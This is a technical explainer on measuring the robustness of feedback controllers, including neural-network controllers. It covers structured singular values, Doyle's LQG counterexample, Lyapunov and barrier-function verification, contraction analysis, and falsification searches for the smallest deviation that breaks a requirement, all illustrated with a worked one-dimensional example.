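When either error is zero, the last term is also zero. With errors of −0.1 and 0.1, the last term is −1.01 and the sum falls to −0.01.

The *structured singular value*, written μ, covers such combinations. Engineers give every uncertain place in the loop its own δ, put these on the diagonal of a matrix Δ, and collect the rest of the loop in a matrix M. The size of Δ is its largest |δ|. The smallest Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0 is the smallest combined deviation that puts the loop on the edge of instability, and μ is 1 divided by its size. The *multi-loop disk margin* is 1 divided by the highest μ over all frequencies and amounts to a robustness radius in the maximum norm. For the satellite it is 0.0997, which corresponds to independent gain factors between 0.905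 and 1.105.

Computing μ exactly is difficult, but efficient algorithms bound it from both sides. An upper bound on μ guarantees a minimum margin, and a lower bound limits how large the margin can be. The general method also covers uncertain real parameters, such as a mass, and unmodelled dynamics, but it assumes that the nominal system is linear and that Δ correctly describes where the deviations enter.

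### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

An optimal linear-quadratic controller that measures the whole state is guaranteed to tolerate a loss of up to half its gain and a phase shift of up to 60 degrees. The example's margins equal these minimums because u = −2x stabilises dx/dt = x + u with the least control effort.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements using a model of the system. Doyle (1978) concluded in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that these controllers have no guaranteed margins.

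His counterexample has two state variables and one input. The filter assumes that the input has its nominal gain, while the real gain is m times as large. The loop becomes unstable once m reaches

1 + 1/((2 + √(4 + q))·(2 + √(4 + n))),

where q is the penalty that the designer puts on state errors and n is the assumed strength of the noise driving the system. Both factors in the denominator are always above 4, so this controller never tolerates a 6.25 per cent rise in gain, whatever the designer chooses. Large values of q and n make the tolerance as small as one likes. Designers of the time often raised these same values in the belief that this would make the loop less sensitive. Doyle concluded that they had to test the margins of every design.

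### The example with its limit restored

Without the motor's limit, the example obeys dx/dt = (a − 2)x and is stable for every a below 2. With the limit, the effective gain (the push divided by the error) at x = 0.8 is 1/0.8 = 1.25 instead of 2. Errors grow whenever a exceeds the effective gain, so the tolerated set stops at 1.25 for starts up to 0.8.

The linear result is correct for starting errors within 0.5, where the motor never reaches its limit. Beyond that, the effective gain is 1/|x|, so it falls as the starting error grows. At x = 0.6 it is 1.67. A linear model cannot represent this, because its response to a large error is a scaled-up copy of its response to a small one.

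The tolerance to lost gain depends on where the loss occurs. If a wrongly scaled sensor halves every reading, the controller commands a push of 0.8 at x = 0.8. The motor can supply that, so errors still don't grow. If the motor weakens, its maximum push falls too, and the system tolerates a loss of only 20 per cent. The linear model represents both faults by the same factor f, so it gives both the same margin of one half.

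For delay, the difference comes from the requirement instead, which is stricter than recovery, the only thing the delay margin covers. If the motor does nothing until the first delayed measurement arrives, a run from 0.8 reaches 0.9 after 0.12 time units, so the tolerated delay is 0.12, not 0.60. A stronger motor would make no difference, because it would be idle too.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes hard actuator limits on unstable systems as "inherently regional". Its stability theorems apply to all starting states, so anyone evaluating a system with such limits has to verify the permitted starting states and the actuator limits separately.

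### A grid of operating points

An aircraft's response to the controls changes with speed and angle, so it has no single nominal point. Engineers choose a grid of flight conditions and find the settings that hold the aircraft steady at each one (its *trim point*). They then linearise the model at each trim point and repeat the margin calculation. They often adjust the controller's gains across the same grid, which is known as *gain scheduling*.

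Pfifer, Venkataraman and Seiler, in *Quantifying Loss of Control Envelopes via Robust Tracking Analysis*, use a grid to estimate where an aircraft stops responding properly to its pilot. Loss-of-control accidents are rare, so there is little flight data for drawing that boundary. Their measure is the largest ratio of weighted tracking error to the pilot's command, scaled so that a well-designed controller has a ratio of at most 1 in normal flight. They propose treating a flight condition as permissible if the ratio is at most 1.3.

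They tested this on a model of a 7.4 kg uncrewed aircraft that normally flies at 20 to 26 m/s with an *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) of 0 to 10 degrees.

| Envelope | Airspeed | Angle of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 20 to 26 m/s | 0 to 10° |
| Permissible, nominal model | 14 to 32 m/s | −2 to 17° |
| Permissible, with 10 per cent uncertainty at the control input | 14 to 28 m/s | −2 to 17° |

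The 10 per cent uncertainty removes the fastest 4 m/s from the envelope. An evaluator who trusted the nominal model would have counted those speeds as safe.

Calculations at fixed grid points also do not account for the aircraft's movement between them. To include it, Pfifer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a *linear parameter-varying* model, whose coefficients change with speed and angle. The bound on the error ratio over the nominal envelope rose from 1.3 to 1.323. They consider this effect minor and attribute it to the aircraft's benign dynamics, although 1.323 is strictly over their own threshold. This method also enforces its conditions only at grid points, so it offers no rigorous guarantee between them. They suggest solving on a coarse grid and checking the solution on a dense one.

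A finer grid would not have revealed the problem in the example. With no disturbance, that system is steady only at x = 0 and x = ±1. Linearising at those points shows that 0 is stable and ±1 are not, but it doesn't show how much drift a run starting at 0.8 can withstand.

### Enlarging a set until a requirement fails

Another approach uses the most detailed simulation available instead of a linear model. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, at NASA's Langley Research Center and the National Institute of Aerospace, developed such a method in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*. The evaluator writes every requirement as a function g of the uncertain parameters p, where a positive g means failure, and chooses a *reference set* around the nominal parameters. This set is either a sphere or a box whose sides reflect how uncertain each parameter is. An optimiser then finds how far the set can grow,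 keeping its proportions, before it reaches parameter values that violate a requirement.

The growth factor at that point is the *critical similitude ratio*. The controller is robust over the reference set if the ratio is at least 1. The *parametric safety margin* expresses the same result in the units of the parameters. If the controller fails at the nominal point, the margin is negative and its size is the distance to the nearest acceptable parameters.

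Suppose an evaluator expects a in the example to vary by up to 0.2 from its nominal value and the disturbance bound w to reach 0.05. Scaling both of these amounts by a factor r and substituting them into 0.8a + w = 1 gives 0.8(1 + 0.2r) + 0.05r = 1, so r = 0.95. Because r is slightly below 1, the controller does not quite tolerate the full expected variation. As r increases, the first failure occurs at a = 1.19 and w = 0.048. This result accounts for the motor's limit because the tolerated set does.

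When a simulation replaces the formula, the optimiser may settle on a failure that is not the nearest one, making the reported margin too large. Crespo and colleagues suggest testing sample points inside the enlarged set and restarting the search from any that fail, but they state that absolute guarantees are not possible. Their method doesn't lose efficiency or accuracy as the controller becomes more robust, whereas random sampling needs more runs as failures become rarer. They also advise readers to treat the result as no more rigorous than the choice of uncertainty set.

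The same calculation can help to tune a controller. In *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy keep the uncertainty set fixed and enlarge a box of controller settings. In the example, suppose that *a* can be as large as 1.2, there is no disturbance, and the controller is u = −kx with the same motor limit. The box around k = 2 can grow until it covers gains from 1.2 to 2.8. It can grow no further because errors grow when k is below 1.2.

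### Bounding a neural network

A neural network alternates linear steps with *activation functions*, which are simple curves applied to the input of each neuron. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, separate the two. The linear steps join the linear model of the system, and a *quadratic constraint* replaces each curve. The basic constraint on a curve φ is

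(φ(v) − k₁v)·(k₂v − φ(v)) ≥ 0,

which says that the curve lies in a *sector* between two straight lines through the origin with slopes k₁ and k₂. The activation function tanh, for example, lies between slopes 0 and 1 for all inputs, and between 0.76 and 1 for inputs from −1 to 1. A proof that works for every curve in the sector also works for the real one, as *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) notes.

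The evaluator first assumes bounds on the inputs to the first layer and carries them through the network to get a sector for every neuron. A solver then looks for a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx decreases at every time step for all curves in those sectors. A further condition keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the area where the assumed bounds hold. A run that starts in the ellipsoid therefore never leaves that area, which proves that the ellipsoid is part of the region of attraction. With integral quadratic constraints, which hold over a whole run, the proof can also cover delays, unmodelled dynamics and actuator limits.

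One sector is enough for the example. For |x| up to 0.8, the limited controller's output lies between −1.25x and −2x. With V = x², the rate of change of V is 2x(ax + u), which is at most 2(a − 1.25)x². This is negative for every a below 1.25, so the proof gives the true limit on a.

The result gets worse if the same controller is written as a network of two neurons:

u = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1).

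This equals the limited controller at every x. Measured from the target, the first neuron's output changes by 0.625 to 1 times the change in its input, and the second's by 0 to 0.375 times. If each neuron has its own sector, the proof must cover the case where the first is at 0.625 while the second is at 0.375. The effective gain would then be 2 × (0.625 − 0.375) = 0.5, too weak to hold the system even at a = 1. This combination never occurs, because the first neuron flattens only when x is below −0.5 and the second becomes active only above 0.5, but the proof still fails for starts up to 0.8. It succeeds only for starts within about 0.66, although the true region of attraction extends to 1.

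*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) describes this conservatism as a drawback of using quadratic constraints. A failed proof therefore does not show that the controller is unsafe. A small certified region may reflect loose bounds, a weak controller or both.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how much the bounds can matter. They analysed a trained network with two layers of 32 neurons steering a simulated car at 28 m/s, with 10 per cent uncertainty in the steering actuator. When they repeated the analysis with added constraints on how steep each activation curve can be, the determinant they use to compare volumes rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The volume of an ellipsoid grows with the square root of that determinant, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large, with no change to the network or the car. The extra constraints also make the problem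 larger and slower to solve.

Widening the assumed input bounds leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but loosens every sector, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the one that certifies the largest region.

Later work extends both the bounds and the margins. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive constraints that cover many max(0, v) neurons together and link them across time steps. They report less conservative results than with earlier constraints that use only the slope of the curve. Constraints that link neurons could rule out impossible combinations like the one in the example. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) defines a disk margin for neural controllers and widens the permitted deviations to include nonlinear or time-varying ones. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with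 Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the network and its certificate together, rather than certifying the controller after training.

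## Proving a safe region for a neural-network controller

For the two-neuron version of the example controller, the sector proof covered states only up to about |x| = 0.66, although runs return from any state with |x| below 1. Newer methods divide the region into small boxes and bound the network's formula on each one. They check a single inequality at every state. If the check succeeds, it gives a set of starting states that no run of the model can leave.

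### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and its value falls along every run. For a system dx/dt = f(x), V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V lists the slope of V along each state variable. An evaluator can compute this rate at any state without simulating a run.

The states where V is at most some number c form a *level set*. A run can leave this set only by passing through a state where V = c while V is rising, so if V is falling at every such state, no run can leave. If V also falls everywhere inside except at the target, every run that starts in the set ends at the target, so the set is part of the region of attraction.

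In the example, V = x² changes at the rate 2x(x + u). Within 0.5 of the target, u = −2x and the rate is −2x². Further out, the motor pushes with its full strength of 1 and the rate is 2|x|(|x| − 1). The rate is negative for |x| < 1, except at the target. Runs therefore cannot leave any level set with c below 1, and the nominal region of attraction is |x| < 1.

A disturbance of up to w can raise these rates by at most 2|x|w. When |x| is above 0.5, the worst rate becomes 2|x|(|x| + w − 1), which is zero or negative up to |x| = 1 − w. When |x| is below 0.5, the worst rate is 2|x|(w − |x|), which is negative only when |x| exceeds w. For w below 0.5, V therefore decreases when |x| is between w and 1 − w. A run that starts within 1 − w of the target stays within that distance, but it may never settle closer than w. With w = 0.2, the safe region is |x| ≤ 0.8, which just covers the permitted starts.

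If the drift rate a also changes, the same calculation gives the region |x| ≤ (1 − w)/a, as long as this bound is at least 0.5. The region covers every start up to 0.8 when 0.8a + w ≤ 1, which is the tolerated set from earlier. An evaluator can therefore measure robustness by finding the deviations for which the safe region still covers all permitted starts. For a neural network, the proof usually finds only part of the true safe region, so this procedure gives a lower bound on the robustness radius.

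### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h proves that runs respect a limit, whether or not they return to the target. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), gives the condition

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. So h may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

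For the limit of 0.9, the evaluator can take h = 0.81 − x². With disturbances up to 0.1, the highest outward rate of x at the edge is 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, so no run crosses the edge. At x = 0.05, the same disturbance pushes the system outwards and V = x² rises, which violates the Lyapunov condition. The barrier condition still holds with α = 1, because h falls at a rate of only 0.005 and the condition allows a rate of up to 0.81.

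With disturbances up to 0.2, this barrier fails because x can still grow at 0.9. The barrier h = 0.64 − x² proves that every run starting within 0.8 of zero is safe under the same disturbances.

### From a checked box to a safe region

Most verifiers check a condition over a box, which limits each state variable separately. Even if V falls at every state in the box, a run may leave the box. Suppose V = x² + 4y² falls throughout the box with x and y between −1 and 1. A run could go from (0.9, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.1), which lowers V from 1.81 to 1.48 but takes the run outside the box, where the verifier has not checked the condition.

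The evaluator therefore keeps only the largest level set that fits in the box. The lowest value of V on the edge of the box is 1, at (±1, 0), so the safe region is V < 1. This ellipse covers 39 per cent of the box.

Digital controllers act in time steps, so a run can also jump over the edge of a level set. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses two boxes to handle this. The Lyapunov function V must fall at each step from every state in the inner box X, except at the target. The larger box must contain every state that the system can reach from X in one step. Let c* be the lowest value of V in the part of the larger box outside X. For any c below c*, runs that start in X with V ≤ c then stay in that set and converge to the target.

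After each step, V is lower than before, so it is still below c*. The new state lies in the larger box but not in the gap, because V is at least c* there. It is therefore in X with V ≤ c, and the same argument applies to the next step.

Suppose the example controller acts every 0.1 time units and X is |x| ≤ 0.95. The system never moves faster than 0.5 in this box, so it moves at most 0.05 per step and the larger box is |x| ≤ 1. This gives c* = 0.95² = 0.9025, which proves the region |x| < 0.95. The requirement is stricter, so the evaluator would choose c = 0.9² = 0.81 to keep every run within 0.9.

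Requiring V to fall throughout the box can make the proof fail unnecessarily. If the box extends to |x| = 1.2, the check fails at x = 1.1, where V rises. Li and colleagues say this requirement is typically too conservative and check the weaker condition that, at each state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. With ρ = 0.9, the example passes even in the larger box, since V falls wherever it is below 0.9.

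### Bounding the rate over a box

Instead of testing individual states, between which a violation may lie, a verifier computes a bound that holds for all states in a box.

Take the two-neuron version of the example controller,

u = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1),

and the box from x = 0.1 to x = 0.8. V = x² falls there if x itself is shrinking. The first neuron's input, 2x + 1, is positive throughout the box, so the rate x + u simplifies to −x + max(0, 2x − 1).

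*Interval arithmetic* bounds each term separately. In this box, −x is at most −0.1 and the other term is at most 0.6, so the rate is at most 0.5. That is inconclusive, because the bound would have to be negative. The two terms reach their highest values at opposite ends of the box, so a rate of 0.5 never occurs. Splitting the box in half, and splitting again where necessary, removes such impossible combinations:

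| Box | Highest −x | Highest max(0, 2x − 1) | Bound on the rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | split |
| 0.1 to 0.45 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | proved |
| 0.45 to 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.6 | 0.15 | split |
| 0.45 to 0.625 | −0.45 | 0.25 | −0.2 | proved |
| 0.625 to 0.8 | −0.625 | 0.6 | −0.025 | proved |

This procedure is called *branch-and-bound*. After two splits, it proves that V falls everywhere in the box. By symmetry, V also falls between −0.8 and −0.1.

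*Linear bound propagation* needs no split here. It bounds each neuron's output above and below with straight lines, and keeps x as a variable until the end. Suppose the input v of a neuron ranges from p to q, with p negative and q positive. Then max(0, v) lies below the line q(v − p)/(q − p) and above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

For the second neuron, v = 2x − 1 runs from −0.8 to 0.6. The upper line is 0.6(v + 0.8)/1.4, or 0.857x − 0.086. The rate is therefore at most −x + 0.857x − 0.086 = −0.143x − 0.086. This bound is highest at x = 0.1, where it equals −0.1, so V falls everywhere in the box. Interval arithmetic gave a bound of 0.5 for the same box because it treated the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers.

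### Branch-and-bound on a large network

alpha-beta-CROWN is a program that applies linear bounds and branch-and-bound to large formulas. The evaluator writes the controller, the model and V as one *computation graph*, a chain of simple operations such as additions, products and neurons. The program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each operation with its lines until only the state variables remain. According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as long as computing a gradient in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

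The program first searches for a state that violates the condition, using gradients to move from random starting points towards likely violations. If it finds none, it computes a bound for the whole box. It splits the box only if that bound is inconclusive. One rule for choosing which side to split is to multiply the length of each side by the slope of the linear bound in that direction and choose the side with the largest product.

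The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The last usually means that time ran out, and it doesn't count against the controller.

In another method, Ledesma Martin and Pauli represent each neuron exactly, using a 0-or-1 variable for any neuron that could be either on or off within a box. A solver searches for the state in that box where V rises most. They still use alpha-beta-CROWN to enclose the system's nonlinear equations between linear bounds, so the solver's answer is an upper limit on the rise. If that limit is negative, V falls everywhere in the box.

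### States close to the target

The change in V approaches zero near the target, so even a slightly loose bound there includes zero and the check fails. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. In the example, the evaluator can solve the system by hand in this neighbourhood because u = −2x exactly for small x. For a network, the neighbourhood needs separate treatment.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a neighbourhood of the target unchecked. They note that the proof can then show, under further conditions, that runs come close to the target, but not that they converge to it. That may be enough for a requirement such as staying within 0.9, provided a run in the unchecked neighbourhood cannot jump out of the safe region.

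In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) add a proof for the neighbourhood of the target that the verifier skipped. They linearise the closed loop at the target, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear model, and calculate how far from the target this function still falls despite the curvature of the real equations. The proof is complete if the resulting region contains the whole neighbourhood. But they estimate the curvature as the highest value among densely sampled states. The true maximum may lie between the samples, so a strict proof would need a guaranteed bound at this step too.

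### Training the controller and V together

Someone has to propose V before a verifier can check it. For neural controllers, engineers often make V a neural network too and train both networks together. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic controller, because joint training from random values often fails. They then train V for that controller, and finally train both together. The training penalises every sampled state at which V doesn't fall by a set amount.

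A penalty of zero shows only that the condition holds at the sampled states. *Counterexample-guided training* therefore alternates between learning and checking. When the verifier finds a state that violates the condition, the program adds that state to the training data, retrains the networks and runs the verifier again.

Hu and colleagues use a verifier that splits boxes until it proves the training condition or the box becomes smaller than a set tolerance. In the second case, it reports a violation, although the cause may be a loose bound. They therefore sample states around the reported box and keep only those that violate the condition.

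The kind of function chosen for V also affects the result. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six kinds on a pendulum that the controller must hold upright and a vehicle following a circular path. The pendulum's state is its angle and angular speed, and the vehicle's state is its distance and heading errors. The functions included a plain network, a simple quadratic and a *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network*, whose design keeps V between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. This guarantees that V is positive away from the target, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check.

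After training, they kept both networks fixed and extended the checked box outwards ring by ring until a check failed. The table shows the average certified area over five training runs, before and after this extension.

| Function V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Vehicle, before | Vehicle, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
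| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

For the pendulum with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, the area grew about sixfold although the controller stayed the same, so the first figure mostly reflected how far the check extended. The best function also differed between systems. The quadratic gave the largest final area for the vehicle, perhaps because a simpler function carries over better to states outside the training region.

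The ratio between the two multiples in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network also affects the area. A low ratio makes the level sets rounder, so they fill more of a square box. In single training runs on the pendulum, the final area ranged from 232 at the highest ratio to 1,511 at the lowest. The controller also differed between these runs, so the change in V may not explain the whole difference.

Training on counterexamples doesn't necessarily produce networks that are easy to verify. Li and colleagues recommend *certified training*, which penalises the verifier's bound instead of violations at single states. If training cannot make the bound on a box conclusive, the program splits the box and continues with the parts. They report that, for a two-dimensional quadrotor model, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

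### Dissipativity: how much a disturbance can do

A Lyapunov function shows that runs return to the target, but not how far disturbances move them along the way. *Dissipativity* limits this effect. It uses a *storage function* V, which is like a Lyapunov function but may rise when a disturbance supplies "energy". Over any number of steps K, it must satisfy

V(x_K) − V(x₀) ≤ the sum of s(d_k, e_k) over the steps,

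where d_k is the disturbance at step k, e_k is the output that the evaluator cares about, and the *supply rate* s says how much V may rise. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², the total squared output is at most V(x₀) plus γ² times the total squared disturbance. The number γ is a bound on the *gain*.

In the example, V = x² changes at the rate −2x² + 2xd while |x| ≤ 0.5. Since 2xd is never more than x² + d², the rate is at most d² − x², which gives γ = 1. For |x| up to 0.8, the motor's push may be only 1.25 times the error, and a similar calculation gives γ = 4. The safe region is larger, but disturbances can have four times the effect within it. An evaluator comparing areas should therefore check that they were certified with the same γ.

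Robust dissipativity requires that the inequality hold for every model in a stated set and that runs stay in the certified region. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* tests this on a pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The pendulum has two states and the controller's internal memory adds two more, so the verifier works in four dimensions. The disturbance can reach 10 per cent of the motor's maximum torque, and γ is 100. The baseline uses matrix inequalities, which represent the nonlinear parts by quadratic constraints.

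| Method | Certified area (rad·rad/s) | Compared with baseline | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 1 | 0.03 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 51 | 9 |
| Same controller, trained V | 10.8 | 68 | 36 |
| Trained controller and V | 12.5 | 78 | 32 |

The verifier accounts for most of the 78-fold increase in area. Replacing the proof method alone made the area 51 times as large, and training the controller and V enlarged it by about another half. The relevant figure for evaluating a finished controller is 10.8, because training the controller would change it.

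A search for violations gives an upper limit on how much a better verifier could enlarge the proven region. With the trained networks, the search found no violation for areas up to 13.1, so a better verifier could add at most about 5 per cent with the same V. A different V might still give a much larger proven region.

The area is also a projection of the four-dimensional certified region onto the pendulum's two states. It includes a pendulum state if at least one setting of the controller's memory puts it in the certified region. If the controller always starts with its memory at zero, the certified starting states may cover a smaller area.

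A second experiment includes error in the model. The force that reaches the pendulum may differ from the controller's command by up to 25 per cent, and the error can vary over time. The certified area rose from 0.80 with matrix inequalities to 8.1 with a trained controller and V, which took almost two hours to compute. The proof covers every motor up to 25 per cent stronger or weaker than the model assumes.

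Ledesma Martin and Pauli report an average area of 821, about 66 times as large as 12.5, for a pendulum with the same mass, length and friction. The two areas cannot be used to judge which controller is better, because the setups differ in other ways. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's motor is eight times as strong, and their proof does not cover a disturbance or a gain bound. Their initial training region also includes angles of up to 12 radians, almost two full turns.

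### Contraction: runs that move closer together

A drone following a changing path has no single target state. *Contraction* analysis covers this case by proving that any two runs approach each other. If one run is the planned path, the other converges to it.

In the example, the gap between two runs shrinks while both are within 0.5 of the target, where dx/dt = −x. Further out, dx/dt = x − 1, so a run at 0.8 moves inwards at a speed of 0.2, while a run at 0.7 moves inwards at 0.3. The gap between them grows at first, but both still reach the target. Measured in ordinary distance, the contraction region ends at 0.5, although the region of attraction extends to 1.

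A *contraction metric* M(x) can extend the region by measuring distance differently at different states. In the example, it could count a gap near 0.8 as longer than the same gap near 0.5, so that the measured distance shrinks as the runs move inwards. With J as the matrix of slopes of f, the condition is that

M·J + Jᵀ·M + dM/dt + 2c·M

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. Here dM/dt is the change in M along a run, and c is the rate at which distances shrink.

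In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) apply this to a quadrotor model with ten states: three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. They train the controller and the metric together, using the verifier's bound as the penalty. The certified box covers positions from −10 to 10, velocities from −5 to 5, thrust within a third of its hovering value, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees and yaw up to 90 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

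Two steps made verification manageable in ten dimensions. The verifier finds a range for each of the 100 entries of a 10-by-10 matrix, and testing every combination of extreme values would require more than 10³⁰ checks. A theorem on such matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Harapanahalli and colleagues also rewrote the condition to get tighter bounds. In a one-dimensional illustration, the usual form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive, while an algebraically equal form gives −5 to 0, which proves contraction.

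Runs can leave the box, and the guarantee applies to two runs only while both of them, and the shortest path between them, stay inside it. In simulations from 100 random starts, some runs left the box but later returned and converged to the planned path. To guarantee tracking in advance, the evaluator has to show that a wide enough tube around the planned path fits in the box.

The method also doesn't limit the controller's commands. In the example, u = −2x gives contraction everywhere if the motor's limit is ignored, but with the limit, a run never returns once it is beyond 1. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave command limits and a proof that runs stay in the region to future work. Until then, an evaluator should check separately that the motors can carry out the controller's commands.

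### Using a certified region as a measure

The volume of a certified region measures how many starting states the proof covers, not how large a deviation the controller tolerates. To get a robustness radius, the evaluator has to repeat the proof with larger and larger deviations, for instance by raising the permitted motor error from 10 to 25 per cent. A region with twice the volume may give a smaller radius if it extends mainly towards states where the system never starts.

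Volumes also become harder to interpret as the number of states grows. Shrinking a region by 10 per cent in every direction removes 19 per cent of its volume in two dimensions but 65 per cent in ten. The permitted range of each state, which Harapanahalli and colleagues report, is more useful to an operator than a ten-dimensional volume.

The proof also requires more computation as the number of states grows. Dividing each side of a box into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two states and ten billion for ten. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoided this by dividing only the ranges of roll and pitch, which gave 100 boxes. That worked for the quadrotor, but a system that is strongly nonlinear in many states may need all of their ranges divided. The number of matrix checks in their method also doubles with each additional state and would exceed a million for 20 states.

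These proofs hold only for the model. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, for example, verify a model pendulum whose state updates every 0.05 seconds. A real pendulum moves continuously, so a strict guarantee would also need a bound on the error from this approximation.

A proof that covers a set of models, such as every motor strength within 25 per cent of nominal, gives a stronger guarantee but usually a smaller safe region. The choice of set also has to be justified. Hu and colleagues derive the set from measurements by requiring the proof to hold for every model consistent with the recorded data. Their method assumes that engineers already know which functions can appear in the equations, such as x or sin x, and uses the data to find the coefficients. If the list omits a function that appears in the real system's equations, the system may lie outside the set, in which case the proof doesn't apply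 to it.

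## Searching for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement

The proofs in the last two sections need the system's equations, but an evaluator often has only a simulator, which takes a starting state and a set of conditions and returns the resulting run. The evaluator can then use falsification, which searches for failures to get an upper bound on the robustness radius.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes falsification as easier than proof because it doesn't have to cover every starting state and needs fewer assumptions about the system and the network. Most falsifiers simulate a run, compute its STL robustness value (the margin by which the run meets the requirement) and use that value to choose the next trial. They stop when the value is negative.

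It is often easy to find some deviation that makes a controller fail. In the Cart-Pole problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that the pole falls if the force doubles from 10 to 20 newtons, but an operator would learn more from the smallest change that makes it fall.

### A search inside a search

The evaluator has to find both a deviation and a run that fails under it. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues use a separate search for each:

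1. The evaluator chooses a range of deviations, such as a from 1 to 1.5 and w from 0 to 0.3 in the example system.
2. The outer search proposes several deviations from this range.
3. For each one, the program changes the simulator's parameters and starts the inner search, which looks for the run with the lowest STL value.
4. The program scores the deviation using that value and the distance from the nominal point.
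5. The outer search uses the scores to propose new deviations, moving towards the nearest failure, until the budget runs out.

The goal is to minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0, where δ₀ is the nominal point and Γ(δ) is the lowest STL value of any run under the deviation δ. The inner search can only estimate Γ(δ), since it may miss the worst run.

Suppose the outer search proposes a = 1.26 with no disturbance. Only runs that start more than 0.794 from the target fail, and these starts make up less than 1 per cent of those permitted. If the inner search tried 100 random starts, it would miss all of the failing ones about 45 per cent of the time. An optimiser finds them easily because the STL value of a run that returns to the target is 0.9 minus its starting distance, so it falls steadily as the start moves outwards.

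Zhang and colleagues mainly use the optimiser CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) for both searches. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the best scores.

Existing falsifiers can also look for small deviations with a one-layer search, which varies the deviation and the run together and minimises the sum of the distance and the STL value. In the example, with runs of five time units, the lowest STL value is −3.35 at a = 1.26 and −20.3 at a = 1.3. Adding the distances of 0.26 and 0.30 gives −3.09 and −20.0, so minimising the sum moves the search away from the nearest failure. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments, where the one-layer search missed small deviations that only just broke the requirement.

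### A score that gives no warning

The outer search is harder than the inner one. The table shows the worst run in the example over five time units, with no disturbance. The last column compares the shape of that run with that of the worst nominal run.

| Drift rate a | Lowest STL value | Similarity to the worst nominal run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
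| 1.24 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 1.26 | −3.35 | 0.28 |

The STL value stays at 0.10 up to the edge of the tolerated set, then drops sharply. It stays flat because the worst run is closest to its limit at the start. An outer search guided only by this value has no slope to follow until it happens to try a failing deviation.

A controller can meet its requirement by a large margin at the nominal point and still fail under other conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) tested a learned controller that had to hold a set speed. The controller met the requirement by a large margin under nominal conditions, but in only 60 per cent of runs under the strongest stress. Some of these failures may be due to a stricter requirement, because the stress test also narrowed the permitted speed error from 5 to 2 per cent.

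The similarity column uses the heuristic that Zhang and colleagues added to the outer search. It joins the states of each worst run into one long list of numbers, T, and computes the *cosine similarity* of the two lists:

similarity = (T_δ · T₀) / (‖T_δ‖ ‖T₀‖).

The result is 1 if the runs have the same shape and falls as their shapes diverge. Zhang and colleagues expect this to help because learned controllers tend to overfit the system they were trained on, so their behaviour changes as the system deviates from that one. For the simulated car, they compare two deviations at almost the same distance from the nominal point. The lowest STL values are close, at 0.130 and 0.125, but the similarities are 0.900 and 0.995, so the heuristic directs the search towards the first deviation.

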